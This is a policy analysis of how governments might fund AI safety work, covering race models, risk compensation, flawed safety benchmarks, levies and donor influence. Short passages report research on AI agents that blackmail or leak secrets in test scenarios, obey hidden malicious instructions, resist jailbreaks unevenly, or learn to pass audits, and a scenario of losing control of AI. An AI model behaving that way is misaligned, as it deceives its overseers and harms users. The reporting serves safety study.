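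The evaluation tested whether a letter telling an employer about its high injury rate would lead it to ask for a visit. Among workplaces with fewer than 250 employees, 10.6% of those sent the letter in April 2011 requested a visit within a year, compared with 8.8% of a control group. The letter produced about 19 extra requests for every 1,000 workplaces. A letter costs little to send, but roughly nine in ten employers with a known safety problem still did not ask for free help.

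Whether the visits prevent injuries is much less certain. OSHA (2023) estimates that they prevent 8,791 injuries a year, with benefits of about $1.48 billion. The injury estimate is exactly a quarter of the 35,162 injuries expected among the workers covered. Such a round fraction looks like an assumption, and OSHA (2023) acknowledges in the full analysis that no empirical study had examined how the visits affect injury rates. If the true reduction were 5%, the same method would give benefits of about $296 million.

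The closest measured comparison is a similar service, the safety visits that a US state's workplace-injury insurer makes to employers. *The Impact of a State-Based Workers' Compensation Insurer's Risk Control Services*, by Wurzelbacher, Bertke and colleagues, compared insurance claims from 2004 to 2017 for 4,606 employers that received visits with those of similar employers that did not. After the visits, the overall claim rate of the visited employers rose slightly relative to the comparison group.

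The result does not show that the visits made workplaces more dangerous. The total counts minor cuts along with serious injuries, and staff may report more of the minor ones after a safety visit. Employers may also have asked for help because they expected more injuries, and matching on past records would not fully correct for that. Still, the result does not support OSHA's figure of a quarter. A government that paid for AI advisers could have the same problem measuring their effect, because a shop that starts reading its AI assistant's logs will find more wrong answers than one that never looks.

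A safety adviser also has advantages that an AI adviser would lack. A missing saw guard is easy to see, the remedy is well known, and the new guard stays in place until someone removes it. An AI adviser could spend a day with the appliance seller and leave it with a sound set of tests, but the developer could update the model a month later. Repeat visits would help, but the government would then have to pay for each firm every year instead of once.

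## Whether cheaper mitigation makes AI safer

A free tool can save firms money without making anybody safer. Public money reduces harm only if firms take more precautions when precautions cost less, the precautions work, and firms don't use the savings to do something riskier. Even the first condition is uncertain, since few small firms use the help that governments already offer.

Large developers may not respond to a lower price either. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* questions economists' usual assumption that a developer weighs the cost of each precaution against the safety it adds. A developer that acts out of habit or under public pressure might barely respond to a price cut. Free tests also still take time to run, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing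 customers to less cautious rivals.

### Cheaper computing in a race

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model a race between AI developers. Each developer buys computing and divides it between performance, which helps it win, and safety, which makes a disaster less likely. In the main version, any developer can cause a disaster, and then nobody gets the prize. Two formulas describe what the computing produces:

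p = B × X_p^β

s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| X_p, X_s | Computing spent on performance and on safety |
| p | Performance; a developer's chance of winning is its share of the total |
| s | The odds that a developer does not cause a disaster, so 9 means nine chances in ten |
| A, B | How productive safety work and performance work are |
| α, β | How quickly safety and performance grow with computing |
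| θ | How much harder safety becomes as performance rises |

If θ is 0, a powerful system is as easy to make safe as a weak one. The higher θ is, the larger the safety tax.

If a developer multiplies both kinds of computing by c, putting the first formula into the second shows that its safety is multiplied by c^(α − θβ). When α and β are both 0.5 and the developer uses four times as much computing, its safety rises by a factor of 1.41 if θ is 0.5, but halves if θ is 2. A developer that began with odds of 9 to 1 would end with 12.7 to 1 in the first case and 4.5 to 1 in the second. If θ were 1, the odds would stay the same.

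Real developers might not expand both kinds of work equally, so Jensen and colleagues calculated what each developer would do if it chose its best response to the others. When the developers are identical, the threshold is the same, and cheaper computing makes a disaster less likely only if θ is below α/β. They checked this on a computer for many combinations of values but did not prove it.

Nobody knows the value of θ for today's AI. Jensen and colleagues cite a finding that language models became more helpful and more harmless at similar rates as they grew, which would suggest a low value. More recently, *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared old and new models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios, with less reassuring results. The rate of misbehaviour fell in five families but rose in four, including Grok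 (by 22.8 percentage points) and GPT (by 14.9). Safety may have become harder to achieve in those four families, or their developers may have put less effort into it.

The number of competitors also matters. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model a race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. In their model, giving every firm more resources always brings that AI sooner, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe depends on whether the number of firms is above or below a critical level. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, because each has enough to work on both safety and performance. With more firms, each puts a larger share of its resources into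 speed.

### Subsidising one developer

A government could instead subsidise a single developer. In Jensen and colleagues' model, a large enough subsidy makes a disaster as unlikely as the government wants. The developer's rivals can no longer keep up, so it can spend its subsidised computing on safety. This assumes that the prize for winning is fixed. If a better system earns a larger prize, the winner still has a reason to push for performance. Few governments, moreover, would want to give one company a decisive lead in AI.

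A moderate subsidy can reduce safety, and the best recipient is hard to guess. Suppose one developer gets twice as much performance as its rival from the same computing, and the government can halve the price for either of them. If either could cause a disaster and θ is low, helping the weaker developer is better, because subsidising the leader would push the weaker one to cut corners on safety. At a higher θ, helping the leader is better, because it then faces less pressure from its rival. When θ is higher still, the safest policy is to subsidise neither.

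Subsidizing the more careful developer can backfire. In one of Jensen and colleagues' examples, one developer expects to lose twice as much from a disaster as its rival does. Subsidizing the less careful rival produces more safety than subsidizing the careful developer at every value of θ they show. When the careful developer gets the subsidy, its rival falls behind and takes more risks to catch up. If the rival gets it instead, it is under less pressure to take risks, and the careful developer will not sacrifice much safety to keep pace. Other values of the model's parameters reverse this result.

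A developer might also be careful because it believes safety is hard to achieve. If only the winner of the race can cause a disaster, and the rival thinks safety is trivially easy, it is better to subsidise the careful developer. If the two disagree only moderately, subsidising the careful one can again do harm.

These results are all about computing that a developer can use for anything, so they are relevant to a government that offers AI companies cheap chips or time on a national supercomputer. A free test suite or a published safety method is different, because a developer cannot simply use it to train a more powerful model.

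### When only safety gets cheaper

The same equations show how much this difference matters. Suppose two identical developers each start with 9 to 1 odds of avoiding a disaster, α and β are again 0.5, and the prize and the price of a unit of computing are both 1. If a disaster happens, the developers lose only the prize. When each developer makes its best choice, the chance that neither causes a disaster is as follows.

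| Change in price | θ = 0.5 | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 81% |
| All computing costs a quarter as much | 85% | 76% |
| Only computing for safety costs a quarter as much | 88% | 86% |

At θ = 2, making all computing cheaper raises the chance of a disaster from 19% to 24%, while making only the safety work cheaper lowers it to 14%.

If the developers had kept spending the same amount on safety and left performance alone, the chance of avoiding a disaster would have risen to 90%. Instead, at θ = 2, they spend 22% less on safety and buy 25% more computing for performance. Economists call it risk compensation when people take more risk because a protective measure has made an activity safer or cheaper. Here it cancels a little under half of the possible gain.

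It can cancel all of it under other assumptions. Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, offer an interactive model of developers that choose a point on a curve, which gives the highest performance possible at each level of safety. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* explains what happens after a safety breakthrough:

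1. Every level of performance becomes safer than before, so a developer that changes nothing is less likely to cause a disaster.
2. Pushing for more performance is now less dangerous, so developers choose more powerful systems.
3. If competition is strong enough, they keep going until the risk is back where it started.

The risk can even end up higher than before, but only under restrictive assumptions that Modeling Cooperation considers very unlikely to hold in practice.

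Developers cannot always trade safety for performance, though. Some may already be at what Modeling Cooperation calls the performance boundary, where further improvement is prohibitively expensive. For them, a safety breakthrough reduces the risk because they have no practical way to use it to improve performance.

Reckless developers are the most likely to be at the boundary already, so even a small safety improvement reduces the risk they pose. More careful developers have been holding back, and a small improvement may just encourage them to hold back less. Only a large improvement is sure to reduce the risk from careful developers, because it takes them all the way to the boundary. The model leaves out the possibility that safety research moves the boundary, which would allow some risk compensation even among reckless developers.

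Both models describe companies racing for a large prize, so they are a poor fit for ordinary deployers, such as a shop with a chatbot. Tsoy's model is a better guide for these deployers. In it, firms raised their safety when further precautions became cheaper, but kept the savings when they only got some initial precautions for free.

### How people behaved in an experimental race

The developers in these models calculate perfectly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had real people play a simple race for money. They recruited players online and analysed the choices of 338 of them. Each player represented a company with one competitor, and in every round both chose whether to develop their technology safely or unsafely.

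| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Steps forward | 1 | 1.5 |
| Points if the rival chooses Safe | 1 | 2.4 |
| Points if the rival chooses Unsafe | 0.6 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever had taken more steps won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the player's share of Unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 60% group who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything.

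Under these rules, a game lasts nine rounds on average. Over nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe would get 59 points each, while a player who always chose Safe against one who always chose Unsafe would get about 5. The table gives the expected points for a player who always chose Unsafe, along with what people actually did from the second round on.

| Maximum risk | Always Unsafe, against a Safe rival | Always Unsafe, against an Unsafe rival | Actual share of Unsafe choices |
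|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109 | 61 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 49 | 27 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 12 | 7 | 56.4% |

The 10% group was the only one in which always choosing Unsafe earned more than always choosing Safe against a rival who could be trusted to play Safe. Against an Unsafe rival, it earned slightly more even in the 90% group, because the Safe player was sure to lose the race. That may help explain why people in the 90% group still chose Unsafe more than half the time.

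Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would be more careful at 90% risk than at 60%, and that players' attitudes to risk, measured with a separate gambling task, would influence their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers later added a 10% group, whose players chose Unsafe more often than the others. But 69% of that group were South African, compared with 23% and 43% of the other groups, so the lower risk may not explain the whole difference.

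If it does, the experiment measures risk compensation. The average setback risk, which is the maximum risk multiplied by the share of Unsafe choices, was about 33% in the group with a 60% maximum and 6.4% in the group with a 10% maximum. If the second group had chosen Unsafe at the same rate as the first, its risk would have been 5.6%. Its additional Unsafe choices therefore offset less than one percentage point of a reduction of about 28 points.

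A rival's behaviour had a clearer effect. In one analysis, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. The claim in the paper's title about falling behind has weaker support. Among pairs who had both just played Safe, a player who was further ahead was less likely to choose Unsafe, but this was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. The researchers examined both questions only after their original predictions had failed.

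The experiment cannot show that competition makes people less careful, because every player had a competitor. The setbacks also hurt only the players who took the risk, whereas an AI accident could hurt bystanders. The researchers varied the danger of choosing Unsafe, but not how much progress players gave up by choosing Safe. They could model public funding more closely by letting some groups move 1.4 steps instead of 1 when they chose Safe, and counting how many more people chose it.

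### Deploying sooner and more widely

A firm can respond to safer AI by using more of it. Suppose better tools cut the error rate of the appliance seller's assistant from 2% to 1%, and the shop therefore lets it handle 250,000 conversations a year instead of 100,000. The assistant's wrong answers would rise from 2,000 to 2,500 a year.

Before the expansion, the shop's staff handled the other 150,000 conversations a year. If they gave wrong answers 1.5% of the time, they made 2,250 mistakes a year. In that case, customers now get 2,500 wrong answers in total, down from 4,250, even though the assistant itself makes more mistakes than before. The expansion would do more harm than good if the assistant started to answer questions that staff handle much better, such as what to do about a smell of gas.

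Economists have looked for risk compensation in road safety for decades. In a 2003 study of American seat-belt laws, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that wearing seat belts reduced road deaths overall, though by less than the government had estimated. They found no significant evidence that wearing a seat belt made people drive more carelessly. Modeling Cooperation agrees that risk compensation usually reduces the benefits of a safety measure without eliminating them, but argues that competition makes AI different, since an AI developer might gain a great deal by being first, whereas most drivers gain little.

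Developers can compensate for a new safeguard by building a more powerful model only while they can still change their plans. If outside researchers publish the safeguard shortly before a release, the developer can add it but has little time to build a more powerful model. Developers have much more time to adjust to a method they expect years in advance.

Some safety work would be useful even if developers used every direct safety gain to move faster. A commenter on *Notes on risk compensation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that such work helps developers agree on how dangerous their systems are. If they disagree widely, the developer that most underestimates the danger is the most likely to press ahead. Public evaluations could narrow the disagreement if developers believe the results.

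Warning others about a danger can also speed up a race. In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026), a developer that finds a dangerous ability in its AI can warn others so that they can prepare. Rivals can also infer from the warning roughly how far the developer has got, and may respond by investing sooner. Ding finds that voluntary warnings still reduce the risk of an accident if the developer gives them only to prevent an accident that would hurt it too. If developers are paid to give warnings, the warnings are no longer guaranteed to reduce that risk. A subsidy helps only if the developer has little to lose from an accident, and even then the government should cap it.

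### What a passed test proves

A free test can do harm if a firm trusts the result too much. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents that operate a phone for its owner. They collected 700 moments at which the agent's next action mattered for safety. For example, a user asks for a song, and the screen shows a page that requires a paid subscription. A safe agent asks before paying, an unsafe one taps the button to subscribe, and a third kind taps somewhere irrelevant, which costs the user nothing but doesn't show good judgment.

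| Agent | Safe action | Unsafe action | Nothing useful | Harmless in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGLM 9B | 19.0% | 9.5% | 71.5% | 90.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.0% | 10.4% | 27.6% | 89.6% |

A buyer who looked only at harm would slightly prefer AutoGLM, which did nothing useful in most cases. If a later version could operate the phone better, much of its apparent safety might disappear.

A bad scoring rule can be just as misleading. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined four safety tests for AI agents. In one of them, R-Judge, a model must identify which records of agents' behaviour are unsafe. The main score combines the share of unsafe records that the model flags with the share of its flags that are correct. Because 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that answered "unsafe" every time would score 0.69 out of 1. That is higher than the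 scores of five of the 21 models tested, all of which could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent.

Wang and colleagues also found that models rank differently on different tests. Llama-3.1-8B did best of 18 models on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, but second to last on InjecAgent, which tests whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. If the appliance seller's assistant reads customers' emails, Llama-3.1-8B would be a poor choice. AgentHarm also counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so it shares some of the weakness of a simple count of harmless phone actions.

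The reply to this objection is that many firms would otherwise run no test. Whether a flawed test is better than none depends on what firms stop doing once they pass. Suppose 20 of 100 firms have an AI assistant with a dangerous fault. Half the firms, including ten of those 20, have staff check every answer, so the other ten faulty assistants run unchecked. The government then supplies a free test that catches 60% of these faults, and every firm uses it. The firms fix twelve assistants, and the other eight pass. Even if every firm then stops its staff checks, eight faulty assistants run unchecked instead of ten. If the test caught only 40% of the faults, twelve would run unchecked.

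In this example, the test improves safety as long as the share of faults it catches is larger than the share of firms that abandon better precautions because of it. Public funders can influence both shares by paying people to look for faults the test misses and by making sure the report lists what the test did not cover. Wang and colleagues recommend publishing every safety score with what it measures, how the testers calculated it and which models they tested. A firm that sees "no leaks in 50 attempts, gas advice not tested" is less likely to send its staff home than one that sees only an A grade.

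False assurance matters even more when money depends on the result. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen's summary of the race paper, concludes that changing the price of computing is not an especially promising way to improve safety, and suggests that a discount for developers who pass a safety audit would probably work much better. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) finds that rewarding developers who follow safety measures can, in several scenarios, speed up development while keeping their choices safe. Both ideas need an audit that can tell a safe system from one that is merely incompetent or has learned to pass, because an audit that counted only harmless outcomes would give AutoGLM the discount before Gemini.

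### Safety research that also improves capability

Some methods that make AI safer also make it more useful, and a developer could use them to build more powerful systems. In the race model, suppose a new method doubles the productivity of safety work. At θ = 2, the safety gain would be canceled if the method also improved performance by 41%. At θ = 0.5, performance would have to quadruple to cancel it. So this side effect is a serious problem only if θ is high, meaning that more powerful systems are much harder to make safe.

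In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) showed how easily people can confuse the two kinds of progress. They gave each of about two dozen chat models a general capability score, based on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They checked how closely that score matched the models' results on popular safety tests, with those results adjusted so that a higher score always meant safer.

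| Safety test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral rules | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups of people equally | 33% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding ruthless behaviour in text adventures | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not just agreeing with the user | −67% |

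For comparison, the ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. A company could therefore train a larger model, score higher on the first three tests and announce progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. On the last two tests, more capable models behaved worse.

Those models are now old, and later tests give less clear results. Wang and colleagues measured how often models used blackmail or leaked secrets in fictional scenarios. Among 21 models from 2024 and 2025, those that knew more tended to behave worse, with a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and safety. When the researchers extended the comparison to 40 models, the correlation shrank to −0.16. The correlation between knowledge and resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards, rose from 0.08 to 0.34 as the number of models grew from 21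 to 41. Both changes are within the margin of error.

Tang and colleagues' phone agents provide a clearer contrast. Claude Opus 4.6 and MobileAgent 3.5 completed almost the same share of ordinary phone tasks, 53.0% and 52.8%, but at the risky moments Claude took the safe action 57.9% of the time and MobileAgent only 15.9%. Systems with similar abilities can therefore differ greatly in safety, so safety research has room to make improvements that better performance does not bring automatically.

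These comparisons don't show how often safety research makes AI more capable, because the finished models they compare differ in many ways besides their safety training. To find out, researchers would have to measure a single model's safety and capability before and after applying a safety method. A funder could require this of any grant holder who develops a training method, and the extra tests would cost little compared with the research.

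A project that also increases capability may still be worth funding, because developers are more likely to adopt a safety method that improves their product. But they will often pay for such methods themselves, so public money adds more when it funds methods that improve safety and leave capability about the same.

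## Who benefits and who should pay

A company with its own safety team can use a free safety test as soon as a government releases it, while a shop with no programmers may never use the test even though its taxes help pay for it. The last column of this table is a judgement, because nobody has measured what each group would otherwise have bought.

| Group | Main gain | What it needs first | Would it have paid anyway? |
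|---|---|---|---|
| Small developers | Tests and methods they can't afford to develop | Programmers, computing | For some of it |
| Deployers | Safer bought-in models, ready-made tests | Staff time, some skill, tests in their customers' language | Rarely |
| Leading AI companies | Outside research, free tests, trained people to hire | Very little | Often |
| Academic researchers | Grants, computing, shared software | Access to models | Seldom, as few have money to spare |
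| Other governments | Tools and results that someone else paid for | Technical staff | A few would |
| People exposed to AI | Fewer accidents | Firms that act on the results | They have no practical way to |
| People who want to misuse AI | Lists of weaknesses | Some technical skill | Some would, and others find their own |

### Specialists benefit first

Apollo Research and METR, among the best-known users of AISI's free testing software, Inspect, had both built their own frameworks before they switched. Inspect saved them work but did not give them an ability they lacked. They therefore don't fit the argument, often made by supporters of free tools, that such tools mainly help organisations that cannot build their own. Small users may be missing from this record, since anyone can download Inspect without announcing it.

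The argument is probably strongest for small developers and university groups, which can program but can't spare several engineers to build a testing platform. Most deployers are more likely to benefit indirectly. Suppose a specialist uses Inspect to discover that a popular model gives out addresses when someone claims to be a courier, and the developer corrects the model. If 10,000 shops use the model, all of them get the correction, even those that have never heard of Inspect. But correcting the model can't help a shop whose assistant has the wrong returns policy.

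Publishing the same discovery could help a fraudster. If 200 shops share the weakness and only 50 run the test and fix their assistants, the other 150 are in more danger than before. Publication endangers the shops least able to use the tool, which is another reason to tell the developer first.

Leading AI companies need the least help, and some public research covers subjects they already study. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counted 1,527 company papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, with an average of 78 citations. Within safety research, the companies' influence was greatest in alignment and in testing before release. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that companies give less attention to problems that appear once systems are in use, such as bias.

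Public research on those later problems would therefore do more for deployers and their customers and be less likely to replace company spending. However, citations show which papers other researchers use, not whether companies have done enough work on alignment.

### Other languages and poorer countries

A free test in English is of limited use to a shop whose customers write in Tagalog. Governments discussed this kind of gap in New Delhi in February 2026, at the fourth in a series of global AI summits. It was the first held in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). By then, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the language of the summits had moved from existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, to "secure and trusted AI".

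Ninety countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the summit's declaration, as did the EU and a United Nations agency. The declaration recognises a "Trusted AI Commons", a voluntary platform of tools, tests and advice that anyone can adapt (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026). A public funder of shared tools would want something close to this, but the declaration commits no money to it.

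Companies made a separate set of promises, which are also voluntary. The signatories included Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and four Indian developers, according to Telecomlive's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence*. IAPP's *Notes from Asia Pacific region* describes two commitments, one of which is to improve evaluations across languages and cultures. The Sunday Guardian reports that this includes developing tests for languages that existing tests neglect.

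*A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) cites a Microsoft Research review which found that many languages with millions of speakers appear in only one test. Translating English tests doesn't solve the problem. Tuberculosis is common in India and much rarer in the West, so a translated health test may leave out questions that Indian patients would ask. A British test might expect an assistant to tell someone with a gas leak to turn off the supply at the meter, but a family in Manila that cooks with bottled gas has no meter.

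Local experts can write better tests. For an Indian evaluation called Samiksha, community health workers explained which words people use and how long they like answers to be. Their work costs more than translation, but the cost is easy to share. Suppose a Tagalog version of a test suite costs £100,000, and each shop that uses it spends £5,000 adapting it instead of £30,000 rewriting the English suite. The Tagalog version then pays for itself once four shops use it. In practice, few shops would spend £30,000, so the main gain would be that more of them test their assistants at all.

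In *What the India AI Summit Leader's Declaration Means*, Chandrasekhar and Ávila (2026) object that large AI companies can take open software and data for free, while volunteers and poorer countries do much of the work. They cite an estimate that firms would have to spend 3.5 times as much on software if open-source software did not exist. A Tagalog test suite would also help Google or OpenAI sell a better product in the Philippines. Filipino customers would benefit too, so the objection is mainly about who paid.

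Some newer licences for community-made data require users to give back money or computing power. A test suite could have a similar licence that charged large companies and let shops use it for free. That would raise some money for maintenance, but it would also require more legal work and reduce the unrestricted reuse that makes open research valuable.

Richer countries can share the cost of research. Canada's contribution to the Alignment Project is $1 million, according to *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026). The money supports Canadian teams, but Canada can also use whatever the other projects publish. A country that can't afford to contribute may use the same results, but has less chance to influence which research the project funds.

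### Making AI companies pay

One side of the funding dispute argues that companies should pay to reduce the risks they create. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality, and a tax can shift it to the company that caused it. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) give three reasons to tax AI: to discourage harmful activity, to compensate people who bear its costs, and to pay for oversight. They add that governments already know how to collect and audit taxes, whereas new AI regulations often need expertise that officials lack.

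A simple levy would serve the third purpose much better than the first. If a careful developer and a careless one each earn $10 billion, a levy of 0.1% of revenue takes $10 million from both and gives the careless one no reason to change. A levy that rose with risk would give it a reason, but officials would have to measure that risk, which is much harder than metering data centres' electricity use in order to tax it.

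A levy could still raise useful sums. A 0.1% levy on companies with a combined annual revenue of $35 billion would raise $35 million a year, roughly the size of the Alignment Project's whole fund. If the companies passed on the full cost, an appliance seller that spends £20,000 a year on model access would pay £20 more.

Faivre and Cen warn that it is hard to define which companies and activities count as AI. New York's RAISE Act, a law on the safety of the most advanced models, defines a "large frontier developer" as a company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and has annual revenue above $500 million, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). From January 2027, these companies must register their details with a state office. A levy could use the same definition, although companies might still move some of their business to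 places without a levy.

The money might also go to other purposes. Faivre and Cen describe a proposal by US Senator Mark Kelly under which technology firms would contribute to a fund for infrastructure, environmental repair and help for workers. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time tax, paid in shares, to start a public investment fund. Safety research would have to compete with these aims. Its supporters have one advantage in that the Senate can pass tax laws with a simple majority, while most other laws need more votes.

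Liability is another way to charge the companies responsible. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026) consider existing law inadequate because courts are slow and most cases settle without experts investigating what went wrong. They return to Trout's earlier idea of a mutual insurer. The AI companies would pay for the insurer's safety research, but they would also own the insurer, which would choose the projects.

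### The case for general taxation

The opposing view is that taxpayers, rather than the industry being examined, should fund safety research. Almost everyone is exposed to AI, including people who never choose to use it, which is a reason for everyone to contribute. General taxation also makes sense as a way to fund guidance for small firms. If a shop's AI assistant misquotes the shop's returns policy, the model's developer did not cause the error, and a levy on small deployers would take money from the firms the guidance is meant to help.

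Levy income would also rise and fall with AI companies' revenue. If that revenue halved, the levy would raise half as much, even if the companies' models were as dangerous as before. A safety institute that depended on the levy might also come to favor the industry's growth.

Researchers disagree about how closely to involve companies. In interviews reported in *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), some experts doubted the rigour and neutrality of industry research. One policy manager at a non-profit funds student fellowships because universities offer ethical oversight and more neutrality. But companies have many skilled researchers and data on how people use their products, so excluding them would make some studies impossible.

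Public budgets are also small compared with those of AI companies. According to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, the US government allocated $1.5 billion to academic AI research outside defence in 2021, about what Google spent on DeepMind alone.

Companies can fund safety research without compromising its independence, which depends mostly on who controls the money once it is paid. If companies must pay a levy to the treasury and a research council spends the money, no company can choose the projects or stop paying because it dislikes a result. A compulsory levy can therefore protect researchers better than a voluntary gift. General taxation is still the more sensible way to fund risk-management tools for small firms.

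### Taking computing from customers or from research

Who funds safety research doesn't fully determine who bears the burden, because chips are scarce. A developer that does more safety research has to take the computing from its customers or from its work on more capable models. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares these two options.

The model covers one developer during the 18 months in which AI goes from automating programming to outperforming top experts. At the start, capability research gets 50% of the computing power, customers 45% and safety 5%. Gan assumes a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI if nothing changes. This figure and the 18 months come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not from data. A regulator can reduce the value of customers' services by up to 11.5% over the period and delay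 each stage of progress by up to 12 months.

Customers' benefit rises with the square root of their computing. Cutting their share from 45% to 35.2% therefore costs them

1 − √(35.2 / 45) = 11.5%

of that benefit. Safety's share rises to 14.8%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. It falls to 51% if the developer does more of the safety work early, since early knowledge makes every later stage safer. If the initial chance is 25%, the early approach reduces it to 14%.

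Taking computing from capability research gives researchers more time to learn about safety before each new ability arrives, but it also exposes people to each level of danger for longer. Under Gan's main assumptions the first effect is larger, so each unit of computing taken from capability research removes 25% more risk than a unit taken from customers.

However, customers also wait longer for better models and for any chips freed when the research ends. The next table compares how much risk each choice removes for the same loss of service, with the result for taking computing from customers set at 100.

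| When capability research ends | Taken from customers | Taken from capability research |
|---|---|---|
| Customers can use all the freed computing | 100 | 74 |
| Customers can use none of it | 100 | 133 |

It is better to take the computing from customers now if their share after the research ends would be above the break-even point of 63.5%. If their share would be lower, some of the computing should also come from capability research.

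This answer depends heavily on how much computing already goes to research. A small cut to a very large research programme causes little delay, so if research uses more than 64% of computing, capability research is the better source regardless of what customers can use later. Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that at least 73% of the company's computing spending in the first half of 2026 went on something other than paying customers, and concludes that the computing should come from capability research. But the 73% includes free users and the company's internal use, so research's share could be below 64%.

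How much customers gain from extra computing matters just as much. If their benefit rises with the fourth root of computing instead of the square root, capability research should always pay. If it rises with the three-quarters power, customers should pay in both cases in the table. Nobody has good long-run evidence on which of these powers is closer to the truth.

Gan measures lost services rather than money, so the result cannot show whether taxpayers or shareholders should pay. The model also includes only one developer and represents its rivals by the 12-month limit on delays. It does give any government that funds safety computing a reason to ask whether the developer would otherwise have used those chips to serve customers or to build a stronger model.

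A rule requiring developers to devote a fixed share of their resources to safety would involve the same choice. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (forum user ptd, 2026) suggests that developers use a quarter of their computing for safety once AI reaches a certain score on an index of its abilities. The figure is based partly on nuclear plants, which often spend 20% to 30% of their construction budget on safety.

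A rule requiring AI companies to devote a fixed share of their research resources to safety would be hard to audit. Gan reports that Anthropic estimated safety at about 6% of its research computing in one week of 2026, based on its staff's best-effort labels. A company required to reach 25% could relabel work on product reliability as safety and change very little. The comparison with nuclear power gives such a rule little support, because engineers know what a reactor's safety equipment does, whereas much AI safety research may fail.

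### When companies fund research on their own products

Company donations avoid the political difficulty of a levy, but they can influence research even if every researcher is honest. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) explains that a company can support people whose work already suits its interests. Suppose five teams study how well safeguards work and five study how they fail, and each publishes two papers a year. If a company gives the first five enough money to double their output, their share of the papers rises from half to two-thirds, even though no team has changed its results or research plans.

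Funded researchers may win promotion and go on to judge other people's applications. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that papers funded by large technology companies are cited more and are more insular in what they cite. The funding may not have caused either pattern, because companies may pick researchers who were already well known.

OpenAI's £5.6 million gift to the Alignment Project is a useful test of donor influence because it would pay for about twelve of the 60 projects at the average grant size. OpenAI says the gift did not influence the selection process and allowed the project to fund more proposals that experts had already reviewed. OpenAI announced the gift in February 2026, after applicants had submitted their proposals, so it is unlikely to have affected what they proposed to study.

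Funders' influence over which proposals won is harder to rule out, since each funder could apply its own criteria. There is no evidence that OpenAI's money went to research that suited the company, but a full public list of who paid for each project would make this easier to check.

Companies may also benefit through the project's advisory board. The UK government's list of members includes Sydney Levine of Google DeepMind and Zico Kolter, whom it describes as a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. The list does not mention that Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024, although this is public knowledge. His position there does not show that anyone favoured OpenAI.

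Undisclosed conflicts of interest are common enough to justify a firm rule on disclosure. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) points out that a prominent article on AI policy did not disclose that five of its 17 authors had links to for-profit companies. The AI Security Institute's overview of the Alignment Project names the funders but gives no rule on conflicts of interest. The Institute may have internal rules that cover them, which it could publish at no cost.

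The larger danger may be that in later rounds, AISI comes to rely on OpenAI for a fifth of the fund and officials hesitate to support research that could embarrass the company, even if OpenAI never asks them to avoid it. Limiting any one developer to 10% of the fund would reduce that pressure. In the first round, this limit would have cut OpenAI's contribution to £2.7 million, and the fund would have supported about six fewer projects of average cost unless another funder had made up the difference. AISI could avoid that loss by accepting the full amount on condition that OpenAI pays for several rounds in advance and cannot withdraw the money.
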